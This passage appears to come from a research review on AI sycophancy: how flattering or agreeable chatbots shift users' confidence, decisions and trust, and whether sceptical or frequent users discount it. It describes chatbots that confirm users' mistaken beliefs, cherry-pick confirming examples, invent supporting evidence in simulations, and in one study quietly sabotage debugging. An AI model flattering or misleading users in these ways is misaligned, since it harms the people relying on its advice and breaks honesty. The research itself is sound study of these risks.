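"No significant interaction" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Take 800 people whose ratings of how right they were have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about the figure in the style experiment. If half get flattery and half get criticism, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(1.6²/400 + 1.6²/400) ≈ 0.11

To find out whether trust matters, divide each half into 200 trusting and 200 sceptical people. The test now compares the effect of flattery in one group with its effect in the other, so it involves four averages, each from only 200 people:

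√(4 × 1.6²/200) ≈ 0.23

Comparing trusting people with sceptics doubles the standard error, and halving it again would take four times as many people. Differences between groups are also usually smaller than the average effect. Suppose that flattery raises the feeling of being in the right by 1.03 points on average, as in the live chat, and that the effect is 0.26 points (a quarter of the average) larger among trusting people than among sceptics. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times its standard error. They would need about 75 people to detect the average effect, but about 4,800, or 64 times as many, to detect the difference between the groups.

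Effects on willingness to repair are even harder to detect, because flattery changed it less and people's answers varied more. By the same calculation, detecting the average effect takes about 470 people, and detecting a difference a quarter as large between trusting and sceptical people takes 30,000. The live-chat experiment had 800 participants, so it could have detected only very large differences between the two groups. Testing some 20 traits makes detection harder still, because each result must pass a stricter threshold.

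The label experiment had the same limitation. Its standard errors imply that its estimate of how much the label changed the effect of flattery could be off by almost half a point in either direction. Even if that estimate was exactly zero, an AI label might still have reduced the effect on feeling in the right by up to 30%, or the effect on willingness to repair by over 40%. The results make it unlikely that distrust protects people completely, but they do not rule out moderate protection.

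### The missing neutral adviser

All the effects so far are differences between approval and disapproval. Participants rated how right they were only after receiving the advice, so a one-point gap in the live chat could mean that flattery raised the rating by one point, that criticism lowered it by one, or that both contributed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval.

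In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral assistant by using a second model call to remove affirming language from ordinary replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this assistant or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. These findings do not contradict the *Science* results, which concern feeling in the right and wanting to apologise. But they suggest that some of the gap in those results came from the critical assistant making people feel less in the right and more willing to apologise.

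How much this matters depends on what advice users would otherwise get. The full gap is a fair measure of the harm from flattery if they would otherwise get frank criticism from a friend, but it overstates the harm if they would get a bland summary of both sides. The choice of comparison matters especially for trusting users if they differ from other users mainly in how readily they take criticism, which the live-chat figures weakly suggest. When flattery is compared with a neutral assistant's advice, trusting users might look no more susceptible than anyone else.

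Ibrahim and colleagues also provide better evidence about trust, because they measured people's trust in AI before the experiment. Their three-week study of 1,364 people did not find that prior trust in AI advice changed the effect of sycophancy on any main outcome, including willingness to seek personal advice from AI. But with about 340 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect a difference in effect between the trusting and sceptical halves only if it was at least about 0.43 standard deviations. The average effect of sycophancy on advice-seeking was 0.19 standard deviations, so the effect could have been twice as large in one half as in the other without the study reliably detecting the difference.

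Approval also comes in degrees, which a choice between two opposed assistants cannot show. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to conflicts. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and affirmative, to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants noticed more sycophancy as the level rose. In conflicts about personal relationships, however, they found the hyper-sycophantic replies warmer than those one level below, so some people may recognise flattery and still take it as support.

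### What human advisers do

Another dispute is about whether AI flatters people more than other people do. The answer matters for estimating how much AI adds to the flattery people receive, but it doesn't change the effects found in experiments. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect. But Meng questions the comparison with humans, because highly rated online comments may not resemble the advice people get in ordinary life, where friends flatter too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic.

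The published reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* argues that no single human baseline can be right, because people use the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. As their baseline, Cheng and colleagues chose people with no stake in the conflict, and they got similar results when they used paid online workers instead of forum users. They leave open whether the gap between AI and close friends would be larger or smaller.

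Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, make a similar objection, noting that argument is the norm on Reddit. They instead had people discuss how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity, in a live chat with either ChatGPT or another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. The gap between AI and people therefore remains when the people are ordinary strangers in conversation, though the human advisers, like ChatGPT, almost never openly challenged the user.

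People in Maier and colleagues' experiment also trusted ChatGPT more than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, whereas participants in the label experiment trusted supposed humans more. The results may differ because of what the advisers wrote. Both groups in the label experiment read the same text, but in Maier and colleagues' experiment ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave its reasons far more often.

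Despite the extra trust and affirmation, donations hardly differed. They averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the humans suggested almost the same one, so people who trusted ChatGPT more had little reason to decide differently. The result suggests that a more trusted and more agreeable adviser doesn't necessarily change what people do, but splitting a prize with a charity is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a friend.

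### Is almost anyone susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", not only people who were already vulnerable. They base this partly on the finding that the effects barely changed when they adjusted for age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and frequency of use. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random assignment had already spread these traits evenly between the flattered and the criticised, so adjusting for them would barely change the average. An average rise of one point could also mean that everyone rose by one point, or that half rose by two and the rest did not change.

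The better support for the paper's conclusion comes from comparing people with different attitudes to AI. In the style experiment, even someone fairly unfavourable to AI moved by about 1.6 points, and telling people that a machine had written the advice made no detectable difference. It is reasonable to conclude that scepticism about AI does not make people immune, but not that sceptical and trusting people are equally susceptible. The attitude results suggest that the effect on feeling in the right differs between the two groups by a factor of about one and a half, and the effect on willingness to repair possibly by much more, but these results rest on answers people gave after the advice.

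"Almost anyone" also covers more people than the experiments tested. All the participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and Cheng and colleagues note that norms elsewhere may differ. For example, in a culture where people expect to apologise even when they feel they were right, flattery might change their opinion of themselves without changing what they do. The live chats covered fairly minor conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and included only volunteers who had experienced something similar.

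The sample may also have excluded the most distrustful people, because volunteers for the live chat had to be willing to describe a personal quarrel to a chatbot. People who would refuse might resist flattery more than anyone in the sample, but they would also receive very little of it.

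## Thirty economic decisions: frequent and occasional users

Agreeable AI looks less alarming in decisions about money, work and risk than in quarrels. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people in the United States make economic choices with and without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot mostly argued for what people were already inclined to do. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it than without advice, and this effect was larger among frequent AI users. Those users may have learned to discount the flattery, or they may have given the chatbot's advice more weight.

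### How the experiment worked

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they could not choose tasks that suited a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. Seven tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had a correct answer. In most tasks, the decision could affect participants' pay.

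Each participant did ten tasks. After reading about a task, they said which way they were leaning, for instance towards keeping more in savings or putting more in the fund. In about a third of the tasks, chosen at random, they then made their decision without a chatbot. In the rest, they first talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots, and their opening message usually told it which way they leaned. One chatbot resembled ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The decisions made without a chatbot provide a comparison that the personal-conflict experiments lacked.

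Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by having another AI model list the arguments in each conversation. In the average conversation, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of available models. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

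### Choices moved closer together

The main outcome was divergence, Conlon and Schwardmann's term for the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Suppose that, without advice, people who lean towards a stock fund put an average of $700 in it and people who lean towards savings put $300 in it, a gap of $400. If a flattering chatbot pushed both groups further the way they already leaned, they might invest $750 and $250, widening the gap to $500.

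The gap between the two groups narrowed instead. On the scale of this example, the ordinary chatbot's average effect across all the tasks would move the groups to about $656 and $340, reducing the gap to $316. In the units of the experiment, the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even a marginal sign of divergence.

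With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart just enough to cancel the convergence that the advice would otherwise have produced.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. The survey defined sycophancy and asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be before asking about its effects, which may have led some experts to give flattery too much weight compared with the other things a chatbot does.

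The chatbot also provides information. In one task, three people each secretly decided how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which was then multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. A participant who leaned towards contributing little discussed the decision with the ordinary chatbot. It expressed sympathy for their caution and calculated that each dollar they put in would return only 40 cents to them. But it also pointed out that the group would gain, and it suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise. The participant put in $1.61. This conversation was more balanced than the average one, because the chatbot raised as many considerations against the user's leaning as for it.

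The wider results fit this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Flattering language predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did. These comparisons between conversations are correlational, since what the chatbot said depended partly on what people asked.

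Convergence does not always mean better decisions, because most of the tasks had no correct answer. A generous person who gives less after a chat, for example, has not necessarily chosen better. Looking only at choices also misses some effects of flattery. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap between people's choices, but it widened the gap in their certainty by 0.12 standard deviations, because people became more certain that their initial leaning was right. This false confidence, described earlier, could matter later if it made people less willing to reconsider.

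The averages could also hide a few people who moved a long way in the wrong direction. Participants stated only a leaning before the chat, not a first choice, so there is no way to tell how far any individual moved.

### Frequent use is not trust

After the tasks, participants reported how often they used AI. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among the 481 who used it less (p = 0.02 for the difference). The two groups had similar gaps when they decided without advice, so the difference was not due to frequent users having more room to converge. Conlon and Schwardmann report no evidence that frequent users were more susceptible to sycophancy.

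This does not show that trusting people are safe. The experiment neither varied trust nor compared people by how much they trusted AI, so any conclusion about trust has to be inferred from how often they used it. Frequency of use is a poor guide to trust, because Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three users say they do not trust the tools.

The weekly users in the experiment rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than the other participants did. This may reflect greater trust, but participants gave these ratings after the chats, and people who got more help would have rated the chats higher.

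Frequent users might also have asked better questions, held weaker opinions or differed in age or education. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned the advice but could not randomly assign how often people used AI. They also compared people who did and did not use AI for personal advice, and people who did and did not use it for work, but neither difference was significant for the ordinary chatbot. The simplest correction for three comparisons multiplies the p-value for frequent versus occasional users by three, from 0.024 to about 0.07, so that difference could still be due to chance.

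If the difference is real, the main result probably overstates how much an ordinary chatbot would make the general public's decisions converge. About 68% of the participants used AI at least weekly, nearly twice the 35% that YouGov found among US adults. Reweighting the two groups to match YouGov's figure reduces the average convergence from about 0.21 to about 0.15 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users may be better at allowing for sycophancy because they have seen more of it. Using AI often does not seem to teach people much about it in general. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 82% of daily users in a 2026 survey said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49%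 right and respondents overall got 48%. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because someone could do badly on such a quiz and still know from experience that chatbots flatter.

Researchers at MIT are running a more direct test. As LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy*, they randomly vary both how far the AI shifts its factual answers towards the user's belief and how flattering its language is. They also ask people how confident they are at the start and how much they recognise the sycophancy. The results could help show whether people who recognise flattery discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann had to infer this from how often people used AI.

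### Subtracting an expected slant

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple mathematical model to explain how a biased adviser can bring people together. Two users are each trying to choose the best number, such as an amount to invest. User *i* starts with a best guess μᵢ and leans up (d = +1) or down (d = −1). The AI has an honest but imperfect estimate, s, of the best number. It wants to please the user but dislikes misreporting what it knows, so it compromises by shifting its answer towards the user's leaning by an amount β, its slant:

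message = s + β × d

The user knows that the AI may do this and expects a slant of β̂. They subtract it from the message, and then average the result with their own first guess:

final choice = (1 − w) × μᵢ + w × (message − β̂ × d)

The weight w depends on how uncertain everything is:

w = U / (U + A + B)

Here U is the user's uncertainty about their own first guess, A is the uncertainty in the AI's estimate, and B is the user's uncertainty about the size of the slant, all measured as variances. Users give the advice more weight when they are unsure of their first guess, and less when they think the AI is inaccurate or can't tell how much it is flattering them.

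Combining these steps for the two users gives the effect of advice on the gap between them:

change in gap = w × (2 × (β − β̂) − original gap)

Only the slant that users did not expect, β − β̂, matters. If users expect the right amount of slant, this difference is zero, and the advice narrows the gap no matter how sycophantic the AI is.

The two investors from the earlier example start at $700 and $300. The AI's honest estimate is $500, but it slants its advice by $100 toward each investor's starting point, so it tells the bolder investor $600 and the more cautious one $400. If both expect this slant, they correct for it and recover the honest estimate of $500. Each then gives that estimate a weight of one half, so they choose (700 + 500)/2 = $600 and (300 + 500)/2 = $400, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $200.

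If they expect no slant, they take $600 and $400 at face value and choose $650 and $350. The flattery misleads each of them by $50, but the gap still falls to $300. Even naive users can converge, because a mildly slanted answer still contains some unwelcome information. They move apart only if the unexpected slant is more than half the original gap, which here means more than $200.

The table gives the final gap for a modest slant and a large one. Without advice, the gap is $400.

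| Actual slant | Users expect a $100 slant | Users expect no slant |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $300 |
| $300 | $400 | $500 |

The column for users who expect a $100 slant resembles the experiment. People used to ordinary chatbots converge when they talk to one, but they lose this benefit when the chatbot flatters them more than they expect.

The model also helps separate the two kinds of trust. A user with high performance trust thinks the AI's estimate is accurate, so A is small and w is large. A user with complete moral trust expects no slant, so β̂ is zero. High performance trust helps when users expect the right slant. In the example with an expected slant of $100, raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the investors closer to the honest estimate, at $540 and $460. But if the slant is large and users don't expect it, high performance trust does harm. With a slant of $300, investors who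 expect none finish at $750 and $250 if w is 0.5, and at $780 and $220 if it is 0.8.

### Did frequent users discount the flattery?

Within this model, Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that occasional users converged less because they expected too little slant. If so, they should also have finished further apart than frequent users after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, since users in the table who expect no slant finish $100 further apart than the others in both rows. The study's results do not support this, because that chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.03 standard deviations in both groups.

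A difference in weight fits the results better. Suppose that everyone expects a $100 slant, but frequent users weight the advice at 0.75 and occasional users at 0.25. When the slant is $100, the gap falls by $300 among frequent users and by $100 among occasional ones. When the slant is $300, the gap does not change in either group. This is roughly what happened in the experiment.

If frequent users simply give advice more weight, they gain more from a fairly honest assistant and lose more when it becomes more sycophantic. In the experiment, extra sycophancy reduced convergence from 0.26 to 0.03 standard deviations among frequent users, but only from 0.10 to 0.03 among occasional ones. This resembles the earlier example in which the trusting user lost more than the sceptic because they would have listened to honest advice. Frequent users did well compared with having no advice, but changing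 the amount of sycophancy seems to have affected them more than occasional users, which qualifies the conclusion that they are no more susceptible.

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the naive-user explanation is right. The difference between the two groups after the more sycophantic chats was almost zero, but the published standard errors imply that this estimate could be off by about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. That margin is nearly as large as the 0.16 difference the explanation predicts.

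Another comparison suggests the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot still narrowed the gap by 0.11 standard deviations among people who used AI for personal advice, but widened it by 0.07 among everyone else (p = 0.01 for the difference). Extra sycophancy therefore reduced convergence less among people who used AI for personal advice. They may have learned to expect flattery, or one of the two patterns may be a fluke. Together, the patterns are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people who use AI more are either more or less vulnerable.

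### When there is nothing to recover

Subtracting the slant works because every message in Conlon and Schwardmann's model contains the AI's honest estimate. Batista and Griffiths model a much worse chatbot, which chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis regardless of the truth.

A user in their number-rule experiment might be undecided between "even numbers" and "goes up by two". The user mentions the second rule to the chatbot, which replies with 8-10-12. Fewer sets of numbers fit "goes up by two", so any particular set that does is more likely under that rule. If it is twice as likely, the user's odds in favour of "goes up by two" rise from 1:1 to 2:1. After three such examples, they reach 8:1, or about 89% confidence.

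A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would realise that it would have offered 8-10-12 whichever rule was true. The example would therefore provide no evidence, and the odds would stay even. Knowing about the sycophancy would prevent false confidence but would not help the user find the answer, because the user cannot recover an honest estimate from the reply. An impartial chatbot would draw its examples from the true rule, and with enough of them a user would reject any rule that did not fit.

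Batista and Griffiths's results also suggest that confirming examples did more harm than praise in this task. Among participants whose chatbot was instructed to choose examples that confirmed their guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Both results were statistically equivalent to those for the ordinary chatbot. A third chatbot was instructed to praise people enthusiastically but not told which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Its results were not detectably worse than the ordinary chatbot's. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments mattered more than flattering language.

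Contradiction was only a partial remedy. A chatbot that chose examples to disprove people's guesses reduced their confidence by 21 points, but only 14.1% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. A possible reason is that an example can disprove one mistaken guess and suggest another. For instance, 2-8-14 shows that the numbers don't have to go up by two, but it still fits "goes up by equal steps". An assistant that disagrees with its users may therefore still not give them a fair picture.

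The bleak results of this experiment are compatible with the reassuring ones from the economic decisions because the studies made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with impartial evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice at all. A chatbot could easily be better than no advice and worse than impartial evidence. The tasks also differ in how much a one-sided adviser can conceal. Someone choosing an investment may hear a few good arguments on each side, but someone trying to find a number rule can see dozens of examples that fit their guess and never see one that disproves it.

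### Averages and unlucky individuals

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues described earlier, some ideal reasoners who knew about sycophancy still became certain of something false. This seems to contradict the idea that users can correct for a slant they expect.

Each simulated user started out undecided about a claim. In every round, the user voiced an opinion, picked at random according to how strongly they believed each side. Each round also had two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply gave one of them at random. A sycophantic reply gave whichever piece, real or made up, best supported the opinion the user had just voiced.

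Naive users take every reply as honest evidence, so each reply multiplies their odds on the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more replies for the false side than for the true one are enough to make them 99% sure of it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Users who lean towards a falsehood voice it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often, which strengthens their belief. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the naive users became certain of the false side. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled naive users less at every rate of fabrication, so the feedback did harm beyond that of false information alone.

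Informed users have to work out how often the chatbot flatters, which is difficult because a chatbot that keeps supporting someone's view may be flattering them, or the view may be correct. On average, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. But in some conversations, the replies happened to look like those of an honest chatbot confirming a true belief.

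Probability theory limits how often ideal reasoners can become confident in something false. Someone who starts undecided and reasons correctly from correct assumptions has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a false claim. In the simulation, that limit applies to the average over all the rates of flattery that informed users considered possible, so the risk could be higher at some rates. The limit is still far below the 50% that naive users reached in the worst case. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a tiny risk matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

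The disagreement with Conlon and Schwardmann is therefore smaller than it looks. Their model shows that users who expect the right amount of slant make no systematic error on average. But even in their model, a user who meets an unusually sycophantic AI moves too far in the direction they were leaning. Chandra and colleagues count these users, whom an average would hide.

The models differ mainly in four assumptions.

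| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Batista and Griffiths | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a sycophantic reply contains | An honest estimate plus a slant | An example that fits the user's hypothesis | Evidence, true or invented, for the opinion just voiced |
| What users expect | The average slant, or too little | No bias | No bias, or an unknown rate of flattery |
| Length of the exchange | One message | Any number of replies | 100 rounds |
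| What the model measures | The average gap between two users | Average beliefs and one user's confidence | The share of users who become certain of a falsehood |

How much users benefit from knowing that an assistant is sycophantic depends mostly on the content of its reply. They can recover an honest estimate from a slanted reply, but not from one that only repeats their own hypothesis. Real chatbots probably give both kinds of reply, depending on the subject. If asked about a tax bill, a sycophantic assistant may shift its figure slightly. If asked whether the user's sister was unreasonable, it has only the user's account to work from and may simply repeat it in more flattering words. Trusting the assistant to be honest is risky in both cases, but scepticism helps much more in the first.

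Awareness also helps only if users know roughly how much slant to expect. Whether experience teaches them this is a separate question. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, someone who expects too much slant makes the opposite mistake. If the AI's slant is $100 and the bolder investor subtracts $300, they treat an honest estimate of $500 as $300 and end up at $500 instead of $600. Their answer matches the AI's honest estimate only because they made two errors that cancel out, giving their own first guess too much credit and reading the advice as more negative than it was.

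All three models treat the AI's behaviour as fixed, but companies can adjust it in response to their users. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and whose users sometimes check the answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best strategy is to make at least some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If they check all answers at the same rate, its best strategy is to exaggerate how far the answers differ from what users believe. Sceptics who check only the answers they dislike may therefore give companies a reason to flatter. Where everyone uses the same assistant, people who trust it and check nothing would receive that flattery too.

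## Repeated use: whether people learn to distrust an agreeable or mistaken assistant

A user can correct for an assistant's slant only after learning roughly how large it is. Experiments on repeated use suggest that people learn this from experience mainly when they find out the right answer soon after getting the advice. Otherwise they keep listening to an assistant that has been wrong every time, and most do not notice when an assistant simply agrees with what they say.

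### Assistants with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five puzzles with an adviser. Each puzzle had two possible answers, and intuition was unreliable for choosing between them. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone sitting in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). Participants first answered 30 such questions alone and said how confident they were. They got about half of the questions right.

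In most of the conversations, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It took the participant's side in exactly two of those four, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer. The models were therefore arguing assigned positions, not simply agreeing. The experiments show how people react to an adviser's record of errors, which a sycophantic assistant also builds up when it agrees with mistaken users.

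The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students would see the correct answer after each conversation. For the last puzzle, they picked the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so any student the model persuaded gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows how often students switched.

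| The model's record | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Among students who did not see the answers, the model's bad record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. The model with the bad record was more persuasive, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.35).

The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because these students had good reason to trust the model, and their trust made them about three times as likely to abandon a correct answer as students who knew the model had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues assigned the records at random, so the experiment comes close to varying performance trust through experience, and trust clearly made people more susceptible.

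But the model was contradicting them. When it took a student's side in the earlier conversations, the student's confidence fell slightly, by about 8 points on average, probably because students were already nearly certain about these puzzles. The result fits the idea that trust matters most when advice is surprising, but it doesn't show how much trust matters when an assistant agrees.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their first two experiments support this. The last puzzle in each was one that the student felt least sure about. Without feedback, about nine in ten students adopted the model's answer, whatever its record, even when told that it might be wrong. The table suggests that trust can also grow when it starts lower, since 67% of students who knew that the model had been right four times followed it, compared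 with 38% of students who had not seen the answers.

People sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it had made errors. In the first experiment, students who had just watched it fail four times rated their willingness to rely on it at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them adopted its next answer, compared with the roughly 40% expected to switch by chance, given how unsure they were. Losing trust in the model's performance also did not give them a clear view of its honesty. They thought it about equally likely that the model had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

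Students who never saw the answers resisted many individual falsehoods but did not become warier of the model that produced them. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

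### Human advisers, flattery and careful thinking

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants who argued for answers they had been assigned. Everyone seeking advice saw the correct answers afterwards. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. People already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

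A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last puzzle, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right on all four earlier puzzles and 55% if it had been right on only two. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This resembles the forecasting experiments described earlier, in which people lost confidence in a machine after seeing its mistakes. Still, even after two mistakes, the AI persuaded about as many people as human advisers who had made none.

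The human advisers were not experts, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People who hear an explanation like that may give the adviser little credit for turning out to be right.

When the model disagreed with someone, its odds of persuading them were 1.83 times as high in conversations containing flattery, after Jones and colleagues controlled for its other tactics. If a model would otherwise persuade 70% of people, that corresponds to about 81%. The model might have complimented people who were already changing their minds, so the researchers also looked at its opening message alone and controlled for how the user had begun. Flattery still predicted persuasion, but only an experiment that randomly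 varied flattery could show that it was the cause. Flattery was evidently not essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles.

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on what psychologists call "need for cognition", the inclination to think hard about things and enjoy it, were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the model's answer. That effect is small compared with the 46-point difference that the model's record made once students could see the answers. It is also a correlation, and the students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations. Students who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability got more of those puzzles right on their own but were no better at resisting the model.

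### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who never learn the right answers can still judge advisers by how often they agree with them. This is more sensible than it sounds. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that a user is right with probability a, and that an adviser who thinks independently is right with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

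If a user is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 0.42 + 0.12 = 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, so agreement is a usable sign of quality. But a fully sycophantic assistant agrees on 100% of questions and is right only as often as the user, 70% of the time. Anyone who judged by agreement would rank it above the adviser who is right 90% of the time.

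*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) argues that people trust advisers who agree with them, and give most weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and accurate advisers influenced them more than inaccurate ones even when participants weren't told the correct answers. This rule worked because the advisers made their judgements independently of the participants, and it misled people when advisers made the same errors they did.

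Agreement also affects whom people choose to ask. In Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, 360 people across nine experiments learned about two computerised advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, they tended to prefer advisers who often agreed with them. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, people who had seen the right answers overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Preferences varied widely among people who had not seen the answers, so a preference for agreement may be one trait that makes some users more exposed to sycophancy than others.

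Jones and colleagues had removed this cue by having their models agree with every participant half the time, whether or not the models were reliable. This may be why people learned so little without feedback. An assistant that always agreed would provide the cue, but it would mislead people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts are consistent with this. A single flattering conversation raised people's trust, and the researchers found no trait that significantly changed the size of the increase.

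### Novices who did not notice

People also have to recognise sycophancy before they can learn to distrust it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. It asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students had up to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. One chatbot was instructed to affirm whatever the student believed and never correct it. The other had no such instructions and usually pointed out mistakes.

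Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in a program's performance with the more corrective chatbot but only 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain not reliably above zero. They asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and relied on both about equally often, but the sycophantic one led them to try to fix things that were not broken.

Seventeen students (71%) missed the sycophancy. When an interviewer asked how the chatbots differed, twelve said they had noticed no difference and five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting or tone. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

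Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic seems to have helped participants very little. Twelve of the 24 said they had seen chatbots elsewhere give inconsistent answers to agree with a user. Only four of those twelve spotted the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. One who missed it had told the interviewer that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt".

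The students got some feedback by running the program and seeing how well it performed. They also sensed that they had made more progress with the corrective chatbot. But a poor score could mean that the chatbot was bad, that the task was hard or that the student had asked the wrong thing, and many students blamed their own questions. Another student kept insisting that a program was not "overfitting" (fitting its training examples too closely to work on new ones). The corrective chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student judged the chatbot by whether it agreed and marked it down as unreliable.

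In Bo and colleagues' study of 24 students, sycophancy seemed to do less harm to those who used AI more. It reduced a score combining the accuracy of students' beliefs with their confidence by about 22 points among lighter users and 4 among heavier ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. This resembles the learned discounting that Conlon and Schwardmann suggested for frequent users. But heavier users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, so if they were discounting it, they could not say so. The estimate is also very uncertain because only nine students used AI less than daily, and the study did not measure trust before the task.

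The experiment may exaggerate the harm and understate how many people would eventually notice. The researchers urged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. They also gave the other chatbot a list of each student's likely misconceptions, which made it unusually good at correcting them. Students had only fifteen minutes to learn their chatbot's habits. Crude flattery is also much easier to notice than agreement in a measured, expert tone. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, ratings of the assistant rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic.

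### Users who did notice

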